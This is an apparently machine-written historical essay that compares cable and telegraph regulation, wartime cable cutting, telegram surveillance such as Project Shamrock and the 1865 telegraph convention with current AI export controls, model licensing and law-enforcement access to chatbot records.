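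The pressure slowly worked. The British company offered to give up its exclusive rights if All America did the same and the South American governments agreed. By July 1922 the British Foreign Office believed the company had done everything Washington had asked, as Harvey reported from London in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*. Hughes replied in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)* that he was still waiting for Argentina's agreement. He also complained that Britain was opposing American requests to land cables in the Azores, the Portuguese islands in the middle of the Atlantic. The Miami cable had been delayed for nearly two years, which its owners could bear because a cable lasted for decades. The licensing sections are still in *Title 47* of the U.S. Code.

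### Why the cables were British

Western Union needed a British partner because Britain had a long lead in undersea cables. London had the money for projects that could fail completely, and British firms made most of the cable and owned most of the ships that laid and repaired it. The tree gum that insulated the wire came to market mainly through Singapore, a British colony. British merchants, shipping lines and colonial officials supplied the customers. The British Empire also had territory on every ocean where cables could land without a foreign government's permission.

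The British network had about 100,000 miles of cable by the late nineteenth century, according to Bruton's *British cable telegraphy in World War One*. Private companies, led by the Eastern Telegraph Company, owned most of it, but governments subsidised lines they wanted for strategic reasons.

When a cable landed in a foreign country, officials there could read or stop its messages, and in a war could cut the line. British planners therefore wanted a route round the world that landed only on British territory, known as the All Red Line after the colour of the empire on maps. The last part, across the Pacific, opened in 1902. The governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand owned it jointly because no company would build it. Hawaii was the obvious stopping place, but it was American, so the first stretch ran about 3,500 nautical miles from Canada to Fanning Island, a British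 atoll.

In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British military planning, counted how many cables an enemy would have to cut to isolate each part of the empire. It found 49 for Britain, 15 for Canada and 5 for South Africa. Britain could probably have managed with fewer cables, and the extra ones were expensive, but they meant that losing any single cable did not matter much.

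### Cutting Germany off

In 1912 the same committee also approved a plan for the Post Office, under the Admiralty's direction, to cut Germany's main international cables if war came, according to the naval historian Boyd in *The security of subsea cables*. Germany's overseas cables left from Emden on the North Sea and ran down the English Channel.

On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war, a cable ship left Dover, hooked five German cables from the seabed and cut them. The cables ran to France, Spain, the Canary Islands and New York.

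Historians disagree about whether the *Alert* or the *Telconia* cut Germany's Channel cables at the start of the First World War. Westwood's *Electronic Warfare and Signals Intelligence at the Outset of World War I* names the *Telconia*, relying on a 1962 book by John Bulloch. Barbara Tuchman's *The Zimmermann Telegram* also names the *Telconia*, based on an interview with a retired officer decades after the war. Boyd names the *Alert*, as do Ashdown's *CS Alert* (2021) and the Naval Submarine League's *German Special Submarine Operations During WW I*. The *Alert* is correct, because she belonged to the Post Office, which had the job under the 1912 plan, while the *Telconia* belonged to a private cable manufacturer. Westwood's account also puts the ship off Emden, hundreds of miles from the Channel cables it was supposedly lifting. The mistake probably arose because the *Telconia* did cut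 German cables later in the war.

British warships then shelled the German station on the Pacific island of Yap on 12 August. In November the Royal Navy cut a German cable near the Azores. The cable from West Africa to Brazil lasted longest, until the British ship *Transmitter* cut it near Liberia in September 1915, thirteen months after the *Alert* sailed.

Britain also targeted Germany's radio stations, because German warships hunting British merchant ships received orders by cable and radio. According to Pattee's *A Great and Urgent Imperial Service* (2010), the colonial secretary, Lewis Harcourt, asked the self-governing dominions on 6 August 1914 to capture nearby German ports and radio stations. Forces from Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the West African colonies attacked stations from Samoa to Togoland. Pattee argues that these expeditions were an economical way to protect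 British trade, because the navy had too few ships to guard every route.

Germany could still send urgent messages, but only through its powerful radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, or over the cables of neutral countries. Britain could intercept the radio messages and often had physical control of the neutral cables. The planners had wanted to cut off Germany's communications, but being able to read them proved more useful to Britain.

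### The German reply

German planners had the same idea, but Germany never controlled the sea. Its ships cut Russia's cables in the Baltic and the Black Sea, leaving Russia without a direct line to France or Britain until the British laid new cables round northern Norway. In November 1914 a German landing party attacked the cable station on the Cocos Islands in the Indian Ocean, but cut a dummy cable that the staff had laid.

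From 1915, U-boats towed hooks along the bottom of the North Sea to cut cables. Crews often could not tell whether they had cut a cable or just dragged it sideways, and one accidentally cut an Austrian cable while training off an ally's coast. A larger submarine cut British cables to Portugal, Gibraltar and the Azores in February 1917, and another cut two cables off New York in May 1918.

The attacks came at a bad time for the Allies. Shortly before the United States entered the war, a British study found that the transatlantic cables might have room for about 3.9 megabytes of American messages a week in each direction, roughly the size of one smartphone photograph, according to War on the Rocks' *Trans-Atlantic Bandwidth*. But Britain could usually repair the cables the Germans damaged, because it had repair ships and escorts to protect them. Germany could not repair its own cables after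 the *Alert* cut them.

Boyd adds that for most of the war the Germans left the transatlantic cables alone, because they relied on those cables for their own messages to neutral America. They made serious attacks on the cables only after the United States joined the war and they had little left to lose.

### Rivals and radio

Britain's lead in undersea cables was shrinking before 1914. American, French and German companies had competed on the North Atlantic since the 1880s. In 1906 a German-Dutch company connected Yap with Guam, Shanghai and the Dutch East Indies, so Germany no longer needed British cables in the Pacific. Japan took Yap during the war. American officials had learned the danger of relying on another country's territory for communications, and the United States objected until a treaty of December 1921 gave it equal access to the island's cable station.

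Shortwave radio did more damage, because from the late 1920s it replaced cables as the usual way to send messages over long distances. Cable companies came close to bankruptcy in the 1930s. Radio needed no route across anyone's seabed, so a country could build a transmitter on its own land, for far less than the price of an ocean cable, and exchange messages with any other country willing to do the same.

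Anybody could listen to radio messages, which was an important disadvantage compared with cable. Near the end of the Second World War, a British midget submarine cut the Japanese cable between Saigon, Singapore and Hong Kong to make Japan send its messages by radio. Cables came back in the 1980s, when optical fibre gave them far more capacity than radio or satellites. By 2022 they carried about 99 percent of international communications, and a law written for the telegraph governed the internet's main routes.

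### Chips at the border

Advanced chips are the AI industry's closest equivalent to the end of a cable, because they are physical objects that have to cross a border, where officials can stop them. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China.

This export control has the same weakness that Western Union found in the Miami blockade. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in a third country, much as Western Union planned to reach Brazil through Cuba. Wilson's government responded by extending its conditions to the Cuban cables. Washington can similarly attach conditions to chips wherever they go, but it would then have to monitor thousands of data centres, whereas Wilson's government had to monitor three cables.

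The terms of approval have also changed. Grant and Hughes asked for benefits to American customers and companies, such as lower charges and the right to land cables abroad. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. That share gives the government a reason to approve more sales, including ones its own security officials would refuse.

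The US government also promotes exports of American AI to friendly countries. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should serve foreign policy and not just approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Britain's Pacific cable meets that standard, because the governments paid for a line to Fanning Island that no company would have built. Helping to pay for a data centre that a rich country was going to buy regardless would not meet it.

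### From voluntary tests to withdrawn models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. As Bharath Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was powerful enough to be covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

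Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both. A company that cannot be sure which users are foreign has to shut out everyone to be sure of complying. The models came back on 1 July, after 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a small group of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

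The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this a compulsory approval system in practice. The reasoning is sound, because a developer will not skip a voluntary test before release if it knows that the government can pull the model a week later.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but criticises the withdrawal as arbitrary. It suggests that officials were punishing Anthropic for the quarrel over military use. Some people in 1920 also connected the Miami dispute with an old grudge, since Western Union had fought the government over wartime censorship. The restriction on GPT-5.6 suggests that the quarrel was not the whole reason, because OpenAI was not part of it. The order against Anthropic was harsher and came with less warning, though, so the quarrel may have affected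 how officials treated the company.

The government reportedly settled the details of the framework in early August but has not published them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

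Wilson claimed a power that no statute gave him, and the courts would not support him. The Commerce Department has a stronger legal position because Congress passed an export-control law in 2018 and exempted most decisions under it from the usual rules on public notice and court review. An AI company therefore has less protection than a cable company got in 1921, when Congress required notice, a hearing and one of a short list of reasons.

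Keeping the test itself secret is defensible, because publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on it. Secrecy is much harder to defend for the list of covered models, the deadlines and the right to reply, all of which the president could publish now.

Delay is also more damaging in AI because models are replaced so quickly. A 30-day review takes up about a quarter of the usual four months between OpenAI's models, and a regulator that made a developer wait as long as Western Union did would in effect ban the model.

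### Permission to enter the market

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need a licence to release a model, so the Commission usually acts after the model is in use.

A model sold from California to customers in Paris now depends on two governments, as a cable did, because Washington can block its export and Brussels can block its sale. Each could demand something in return for permission. The EU, with its large market, could in principle ask for the kind of reciprocity Grant wanted, such as a promise that Europeans will not suddenly lose access. But the AI Act lets the Commission act over safety and compliance, and has no counterpart to the 1921 Act's provision that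 a licence could be refused to help secure cable rights in other countries.

The Commission has no equivalent of a cable landing site to control, so its power over an AI company depends on the company having European customers, offices or money to lose. That gives it power over OpenAI or Google, but it can do little about an open-weight model that a European has already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about American rules, and argues that controls can still work after publication if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

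In the United States, three bills would put licensing or something close to it on a statutory footing. Transformer compared them in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This is the closest to the 1921 Act.
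- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have less to measure a model against.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to begin.

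None of them had become law by early December. The 1921 Act passed quickly because a cable was floating off Miami and the courts had just told the government that it needed a statute. The AI companies have less reason to go to court, because a lawsuit over the June withdrawal would have taken longer than the withdrawal did, and each company needs the government's goodwill for its next release.

### How good is the comparison with British cables?

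The writer Aashish Reddy compares countries that depend on foreign AI with those that depended on British cables. He attributes Britain's power to high fixed costs, network effects and control of scarce necessities such as landing sites and repair ships. He argues that its rules worked more through routing, prices and censorship than through treaties, and that radio and rival cables limited its power by giving others alternatives. He concludes that countries should buy from several suppliers, make it easy to switch and build some capacity of their own.

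The comparison between undersea cables and AI holds for scarce necessities. Repair ships mattered more in 1914 than the length of anyone's network, and advanced chips have a similar place in AI. The comparison works less well for network effects, which hardly matter for AI models. It also leaves out most of the Royal Navy's role. Germany had cable ships and skilled engineers, but the Royal Navy prevented it from keeping a British cable cut or mending its own. By contrast, the United States has power over AI because the leading companies are American and must obey its orders.

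Foreign control of a technology is only one reason that substitutes develop. Britain's use of its cables as a weapon made other governments want their own cables, as the American interest in Yap shows. But shortwave radio came from engineers who found that it reached further than expected, and it would probably have ruined the cable companies even without a war. Chinese developers likewise have commercial reasons to improve their models with or without American restrictions. Export controls may speed them up by giving them a protected market, or slow them down by keeping chips from them, and the cable history cannot show which effect is larger.

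Using several suppliers, as Reddy advises, protects a government less if one event can cut off all of them. Germany had five cables in the Channel, and one ship cut them all in a few hours because they lay close together. In 1911 the British calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain. A government that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could lose all three through one order from Washington. If it also kept a copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, one order would no longer be enough, though the copy would slowly fall behind newer models.

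## Secrecy, censorship and government access to messages

Telegrams were easy to read because the operators at both ends saw the full text. Telegraph companies also kept copies, which governments wanted to see. According to *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence*, an 1879 article by the Michigan judge Thomas Cooley, the companies kept them mainly to defend themselves if a customer complained of a mistake or a forged message. Governments could also gain access by changing the route a message took. When Britain cut Germany's cables in 1914, German messages moved to routes where the British could read them.

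### Secrecy laws and private codes

*Reversing The Whispering Gallery of Dionysius* (Jepsen, 2014) recounts that New York made it a crime in 1850 for an operator to use or reveal a message without the sender's or recipient's consent, and that Pennsylvania followed a year later. The telegraph superintendent George Prescott wrote in 1860 that operators were too honourable to need such laws or an oath of secrecy. But these protections only covered gossip by staff. In 1855 Pennsylvania ordered companies to keep copies of all messages for three years and to produce them when a court issued a subpoena.

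Merchants, brokers and reporters protected their messages with codes. Hassard, in *Cryptography in Politics* (1879), describes one whose code book gave each of 25,000 words a number. The sender and recipient agreed on a secret number, such as 2,500, which the sender added to the number of each word. "Send" was word 20,364, so the sender wrote word 22,864, "unbounded". The operator saw "Send me money" as "unbounded pianist precipitation". Anyone who had the code book and guessed one word correctly could work out the secret number, so careful users changed it from word to word.

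The US government first seized telegrams on a large scale on 20 May 1861, five weeks into the Civil War. Marshals entered telegraph offices in the major cities and took copies of every telegram from the previous year, including more than 255,000 in Chicago. Critics said the seizure violated the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, because the order did not specify which telegrams the marshals could take. The search found little. Clerks had to read the telegrams one by one, and a Confederate sympathiser in the Washington office had already burned the messages that would have incriminated him.

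### Congress and the election of 1876

Western Union often told Congress that a private company would guard people's messages better than the government, but its own record was mixed. In 1868 it handed over telegrams to Benjamin Butler, who was leading the House's prosecution of President Andrew Johnson and suspected that someone had bribed senators. A Nashville newspaper wrote that if the company would not defend its customers in court, it had given up one of the best arguments against a government telegraph.

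Western Union fought harder after the presidential election of November 1876. The result depended on disputed votes from four states. In December a House committee led by William Morrison, a Democrat, went to New Orleans to investigate alleged Republican fraud. Relying on the House's general power to demand evidence, it told the company's local manager to produce telegrams between Louisiana's Republican governor and his party's leaders. William Orton, Western Union's president, instructed him to refuse. Orton wrote that the committee wanted his staff to "become spies and detectives" against their customers, and warned that if one party's telegrams came out, the other's would too. He promised, however, to obey an order from the full House.

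His warning came true within days. On 19 December the Democratic speaker of the House summoned Orton to appear with the Louisiana telegrams. The same day a Republican senator, Oliver Morton, demanded telegrams about an alleged Democratic payment of $8,000 for an electoral vote in Oregon. Orton answered that he did not personally have the messages, and pleaded illness. The House committee voted to hold him in contempt, and the speaker then summoned the company's whole executive committee under threat of prison.

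According to a letter of January 1877 in the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *The Comley Letter*, Attorney General Alphonso Taft hoped that the courts would rule on the House's demand. They never did, because the company's executive committee gave in on 19 January. Jepsen says the committee released about 3,000 telegrams, while Paul Haworth's *The Hayes-Tilden Disputed Election of 1876* (1906) gives more than 30,000. The larger number is more likely to be the final total, since Jepsen's source is a newspaper report from the day after the agreement, when the company still had to search its files.

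The telegrams had little effect on the outcome. A special commission awarded the presidency to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, and the committees returned the telegrams to Western Union, which burned them. But about 750 were missing. In 1878 the messenger of Morton's Senate committee had them, and some reached the *New York Tribune*, a strongly Republican newspaper, which broke the codes and published the messages that October. They showed Democratic agents discussing an $80,000 payment to the board that certified South Carolina's votes, and similar deals in Florida, though none of these deals went through.

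The telegrams exposed corruption, and Hassard, who helped decode them, thought Congress should collect and publish political messages after every election. But this leak came from a Republican committee and damaged only the Democrats. The surviving Republican telegrams were harmless. Democrats alleged that Orton had let Republicans remove the others, but could not prove it. A telegraph company could also take sides without any government demand. The History News Network repeats the writer Tim Wu's claim that, just after the election, Western Union leaked a telegram showing Democratic doubts about the result.

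### Letters had better protection

Judges who allowed subpoenas for telegrams argued that criminals would otherwise have a perfectly safe way to plot. Cooley answered that the mail already gave them one. The public accepted this because opening everyone's letters would do far more harm than good, even if it caught the occasional thief. He also thought telegrams were worse evidence than letters, because people paid by the word and left out so much that a stranger could easily misread them. He wrote that if a state required secrecy and its courts then ordered disclosure, it "makes the promise of the law a deception".

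In 1880 Missouri's supreme court accepted part of this argument. A lower court had demanded a large number of telegrams covering fifteen months for a gambling investigation. The supreme court held that a demand had to identify the particular messages wanted. According to Jepsen, other states followed this rule for the rest of the century.

Anuj Desai argues in *Wiretapping Before the Wires* that American constitutional protection for private messages grew out of the history of the post office. If so, Americans may have lost some protection for their telegrams when Congress left the telegraph to private companies. Western Union's defenders had warned that party officials would read telegrams in a government system, but letters in the government's post office had stronger protection than telegrams in Western Union's files.

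Congress again demanded telegrams in bulk in 1935, when a Senate committee under Hugo Black was investigating opponents of President Franklin Roosevelt's policies. The committee got copies of millions of telegrams with the help of the Federal Communications Commission, according to the historian David Beito. The publisher William Randolph Hearst and others sued, and court rulings in 1936 limited the committee's powers.

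### British censorship and neutral America

During the First World War, governments read telegrams in bulk rather than requesting particular ones. On 1 August 1914 Germany set up military censorship and banned private codes, according to EHNE, a digital encyclopedia of European history. Neutral Denmark secretly ordered its telegraph staff to intercept "sensational and false messages" about the country. Britain soon had the greatest reach because much of the world's telegraph traffic passed through its territory or over its companies' cables. Its Telegraph Act of 1863 let a minister take control of private wires in an emergency, and the international telegraph convention let governments stop private telegrams.

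British censors could therefore read a message from New York to Copenhagen, although the United States and Denmark were both neutral. Restrictions on codes made this worse for merchants, who used codes to fit quantities, dates and prices into a few words. Under a full ban, Frank Primrose would have had to replace his code word "bay" with "I have bought", which would have cost more to send and let a foreign official see what he was doing.

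The US government raised the censorship with London. The State Department's *Censorship of the cables by belligerent governments* lists six messages that American and British diplomats sent about it between 21 and 23 December 1914, and a seventh from early January. The censorship continued, and Washington had little leverage because nearly all the working cables to Europe came ashore in Allied territory.

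Britain also used its position to collect intelligence. After Britain cut Germany's cables, the United States let the German government send messages over American channels. In January 1917 the German foreign secretary, Arthur Zimmermann, used this route to propose an alliance with Mexico. The telegram went from Berlin through Copenhagen and London to Washington, and British codebreakers read it on the way, intercepting traffic that a neutral government had agreed to carry. President Woodrow Wilson cited the telegram when he asked Congress for war in April. The United States then censored cables too, so it could no longer credibly object. The censorship ended in 1919.

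### The Black Chamber

American officials wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams in peacetime. In 1919 the State and War Departments set up a secret office, later known as the Black Chamber, under Herbert Yardley, who had run the Army's wartime code section. The State Department was not allowed to pay for the office in Washington, so Yardley worked from a house in Manhattan and pretended to run a company that made commercial codes.

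The Black Chamber no longer had a wartime law entitling it to telegrams, so it depended on the telegraph companies to hand over copies in secret. Western Union, headed by Newcomb Carlton, was among those that agreed. The Black Chamber's most useful work was breaking Japanese codes, which gave American diplomats advance knowledge of Japan's position at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22.

Henry Stimson closed the office in 1929, soon after he became secretary of state, because he thought that "gentlemen do not read each other's mail". The companies' customers and most of Congress had not known that the office was reading messages. In 1931 Yardley published a book revealing that he had broken the codes of nineteen countries. The government considered prosecuting him but found no law that he had violated.

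### Project Shamrock

During the Second World War, censorship laws again gave the military every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army wanted to keep receiving foreign governments' messages after the war ended, and sent two men to New York to ask the three main companies. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the 1976 report of a Senate investigation, describes what happened:

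- An official at ITT refused "very definitely and finally".
- A vice president of Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled that the plan was illegal.
- On 21 August the Army's men went back to ITT and suggested to a vice president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. ITT's president then agreed, on the same condition as Western Union.
- RCA's president was willing, but also wanted to hear from the attorney general.

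The companies' lawyers had all advised against taking part. The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who handled a telegram to reveal its contents. The executives were also afraid of the communications workers' union, which had reported much smaller breaches of the rules. The Senate investigators found no proof that the attorney general gave the assurance in 1945, but Western Union and ITT were taking part by 1 September and RCA by 9 October.

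The companies remained nervous. In December 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, but that he could not bind his successors. The next June his department asked Congress to change the law. A Senate committee approved the amendment, but not unanimously, and the department did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The companies received one more assurance in 1949 and apparently never asked for another.

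RCA and ITT gave the government nearly all their international telegrams, including those of ordinary Americans. Western Union sorted its own traffic and gave the government copies of certain foreign messages and of all messages sent to one country. The National Security Agency (NSA), which President Harry Truman created by secret order without an act of Congress, took over the programme in 1952.

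RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA could sort them by computer. In 1861 the government's clerks had more telegrams than they could handle, but a computer could pick out the few that named someone on the NSA's "watch lists", which came to include Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. In the programme's last few years analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

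The companies never asked what the NSA was doing with the messages. According to a public hearing of the Church Committee (1975), they decided at the start to keep no documents about the arrangement. Most of their executives eventually forgot about it. In 1968 a vice president of Western Union International found the NSA's microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company's president told staff to find out whose it was and why it was there, but the courier who collected the film did not know the basis for the arrangement either. The company continued to supply some messages until 1972.

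Defence Secretary James Schlesinger ended Shamrock on 15 May 1975, while the Senate was investigating the intelligence agencies. The NSA said the programme ended because it was producing less useful intelligence and the risk of exposure had grown. It had run for almost thirty years without a court ruling on it.

### The fewer the companies, the fewer to persuade

The Army needed only three companies to agree, so its representatives could tell ITT exactly who else was taking part. If each company had a one-in-five chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance that all would agree was about 51 percent with three companies and about 11 percent with ten. In reality the companies influenced one another, and ITT's refusal lasted three days at most. Keeping the secret for decades would also have been harder with ten companies.

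Federal regulation of all three companies' rates did not prevent this, because the NSA could copy a customer's telegram however reasonable the rate. Regulation may even make a company less willing to refuse the government, since it needs the government's approval in other matters. The companies and the NSA denied that there had been any payment or favour.

A dominant company can also be better at resisting government demands. Orton was able to defy the House for a month, and Western Union won the Missouri case. But those demands were public, so Orton's customers were watching, and the Nashville newspaper had already shown how giving in would hurt him. In 1945 a refusal would have brought a company no credit, because nobody would have known about it. Secrecy and the small number of companies together made Shamrock easy. Having more companies makes only bulk collection harder, because an investigator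 who wants one person's messages needs only that person's company.

### Warrants for chatbot records

AI companies store conversations too, partly so that users can return to them. In October 2025, Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes that federal agents had obtained a warrant for ChatGPT records (*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, 2025). The agents had been trying since 2019 to identify a suspected operator of at least 15 dark web forums, some of which carried child abuse images, according to heise online's *Precedent*. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and replies, according to the Stanford CIS blog (2025). The agents used these to ask OpenAI whose account it was. The prompts seemed to have nothing to do with the crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

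Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because investigators start with the words and look for the person who wrote them. It is more precise than the Missouri demand for fifteen months of telegrams, since the agents knew which prompts they wanted. But finding a match can mean searching the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. A reverse warrant is fair when the prompt is so long and unusual that only one person is likely to have typed it, but a warrant for everyone who asked about a particular poison would also identify novelists and worried parents.

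The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a known suspect's conversations with its Grok chatbot. Stanford CIS (2026) takes this as further evidence that federal policy is to get a warrant for AI conversations. Such a policy is much better than Shamrock, although the government can change a policy more easily than a law. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before the company gives user data to American authorities, except in emergencies.

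OpenAI's *Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and 10 emergency requests. These are tiny numbers for a service that had about 800 million users. They leave out national security requests, which the US government requires companies to report separately, so they cannot rule out something like Shamrock. The number of requests also doesn't show how much data they cover, as Shamrock began with one request to each of three companies.

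Courts can also order a company to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025 the judge handling news publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted. The requirement to keep new conversations ended that September. The order was meant to preserve evidence for a private lawsuit, but a government could also have requested the conversations while they existed.

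### When the company is also looking

Courts held that a telegraph operator could not refuse a telegram even if it served an immoral purpose. AI companies, by contrast, search conversations for misuse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which someone appears to be planning to hurt others, and that it may tell the police if the threat is imminent.

Governments are pushing companies to monitor users' messages more closely. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the Florida Attorney General's Office demanded internal policies and organisation charts from OpenAI. A company that notices someone planning a shooting should act. But a system that searches for threats of violence could also search for protest plans or the names on a list. The NSA's watch lists grew in much the same way, as other agencies sent it more names.

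Shamrock's computers searched messages for names, and people had to read the matches. An AI model could read every conversation and identify users who seemed angry with the government, so a government could now use a bulk collection that would have swamped the NSA's analysts in 1975.

### What a conversation reveals

People decided what to say in a telegram and whom to tell, and kept it short to save money, whereas they ask chatbots things they have told nobody. According to eWEEK's *Florida AG's OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*, records linked to the man accused of the Florida shooting include questions about suicide, when the student union would be busiest, and how many victims usually attract media attention. No telegram company would have held a record like that. It would be important evidence at a trial, but a similar record could ruin an innocent person who was writing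 a crime novel or had dark thoughts and never acted on them.

eWEEK points out that without ChatGPT's replies, it is hard to tell whether it helped the suspect or tried to refuse. The same record can therefore be evidence against both the user and the company, which gives the company its own reasons to keep or delete it.

AI users also lack the telegraph customer's best defence, which was to write in code. A merchant could send "unbounded pianist precipitation" because the operator did not need to understand the message, but someone who wants a chatbot's advice about a divorce has to explain the divorce. Running an open-weight model on the user's own computer avoids the problem, because no company holds a copy of the conversation, but most people will go on using the companies' services.

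The most useful protections for users are a law that forbids companies to hand over conversations voluntarily and short limits on how long companies keep them. Such a law would have stopped Project Shamrock only if someone had enforced it, because the 1934 Communications Act already forbade disclosure and the government that should have enforced it was the one asking for the telegrams. Deletion protects users even when nobody enforces the law, because the company has nothing left to hand over. It would also destroy evidence that a murder victim's family might need, so a company could keep a conversation longer when a court orders it to or when its reviewers find a specific threat.

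## The International Telegraph Convention

A national secrecy law protected a telegram only inside one country, and in the early years telegrams could barely cross borders. In 1852 France and the Grand Duchy of Baden, a neighbouring German state, shared a telegraph office in Strasbourg with one clerk from each side. When a message came in from Paris, the French clerk wrote it on a form and handed it to the Baden clerk, who translated it into German and retransmitted it, according to *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a history by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which grew out of these arrangements.

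Senders in Britain had even more to arrange. To send a message to the Continent, they had to choose a British company, a Channel cable, a route through Europe, and a postman, runner or rider to deliver it at the far end (Richardson 2015, *The cost of a telegram*). Each network had its own word limits and minimum charge, and some accepted only certain languages, so a careful sender wrote to satisfy the strictest network's rules. At every handover, an operator who might not know the language copied out the message. If it arrived garbled, the sender could get back only the fee.

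### The regional unions

Prussia had the strongest reason to fix this, because other German states lay between its province of Westphalia and the rest of the country. By the end of the 1840s it had signed fifteen telegraph treaties with its German neighbours. On 3 October 1849, Prussia and Austria signed a treaty that created a line between Berlin and Vienna, with a shared office at Oderberg, on the Austrian side. Austrian messages had priority on even dates and Prussian messages on odd ones.

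In July 1850 Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony formed the Austro-German Telegraph Union. Its founding text, the *State Treaty between Austria, Prussia, Bavaria and Saxony of 25 July 1850*, already contained much of the later international law. Anyone could use the telegraph, and the staff swore an oath of secrecy. Stations had to refuse private messages that broke the law or offended public morality, and a government could suspend a line if it told the others. Private senders had to write in German, without codes. *Access for all* (Schipper 2011) notes that in October 1851 the union ended the copying of messages at its internal borders by running its lines straight across them.

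The 1850 treaty divided the charge for each message among the members by the distance it travelled in each state, "pending further agreement". Richardson describes a different rule, under which the union pooled its international income and shared it by the length of line each state had built. The pool probably came later, since the treaty's rule was provisional. Pooling gave every member a reason to build, because a state that owned 3,000 of the network's 4,000 kilometres would receive three-quarters of the income even if most messages used the other 1,000.

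Belgium, France, Sardinia, Spain and Switzerland formed a second union, the Western Europe Telegraph Union, in December 1855. It paid each state by the straight-line distance a message covered in its territory, so a state earned nothing extra for a winding line. It also paid states for carrying messages between two other countries. This suited Switzerland, which was small but central, and whose telegraph would have lost money on domestic messages alone.

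Fari (2015), in *The Formative Years of the Telegraph Union*, argues that the two unions differed mostly over price, though historians have often presented them as a German bloc and a French one. At talks in Berlin in 1855 the Prussian delegate refused to accept lower common rates, and the states that wanted them went ahead on their own. Apart from tariffs, the two unions' rules were almost identical. By the end of 1858, however, three separate conventions were in force, and one telegram could come under each of them in turn as it crossed Europe.

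### Paris, 1865

Napoleon III invited the governments of Europe to Paris to replace the overlapping agreements with one. The conference opened on 1 March 1865 with delegates from twenty states. According to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, the diplomats left the drafting to a committee that met sixteen times and was made up mostly of the directors of national telegraph services. The ambassadors signed the resulting convention on 17 May, and it took effect on 1 January 1866.

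The 63 articles, reprinted in ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris*, mixed principles with office routine. The main ones were these:

- Everyone had the right to send international telegrams (Article 4), and governments promised to keep them secret (Article 5). But governments accepted no liability for the service (Article 6).
- Each state had to set aside enough special wires for international traffic, and connect the busiest cities directly where it could (Article 1).
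- A telegram between any two member states cost the same by a given route, whichever towns it connected, except that a large state could split its territory into two zones (Article 30). The franc was the common unit.
- Governments could write in cipher. Private senders could do so only between two states that both allowed it, but a state that banned private ciphers still had to pass them through to other countries (Article 9).
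- States outside the convention could join on request (Article 60), and the members would meet regularly to revise it (Article 56).

The minimum charge covered twenty words, and each further ten words, or part of ten, added half that amount. If twenty words cost 4 francs, twenty-one cost 6. The minimum encouraged people to pad short messages to twenty words, which kept the wires needlessly busy.

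The French foreign minister, Édouard Drouyn de Lhuys, called the delegates "a veritable Peace Congress", reasoning that wars often started from misunderstandings. Six months after the convention took effect, three of its signatories were at war, with Austria fighting Prussia and Italy.

### A bureau and a shorter treaty

The next conference, in Vienna in 1868, created a permanent bureau in Berne, the Swiss capital. The bureau collected and published information about lines, tariffs and stoppages, and prepared proposals for later conferences. The Swiss government supervised it and all the members paid for it. Fari argues that the founders meant it to be purely administrative but that it outgrew that role. Drafting the text for a conference gives an office influence even without a vote, and the bureau drafted the most important text, for the St Petersburg conference of 1875.

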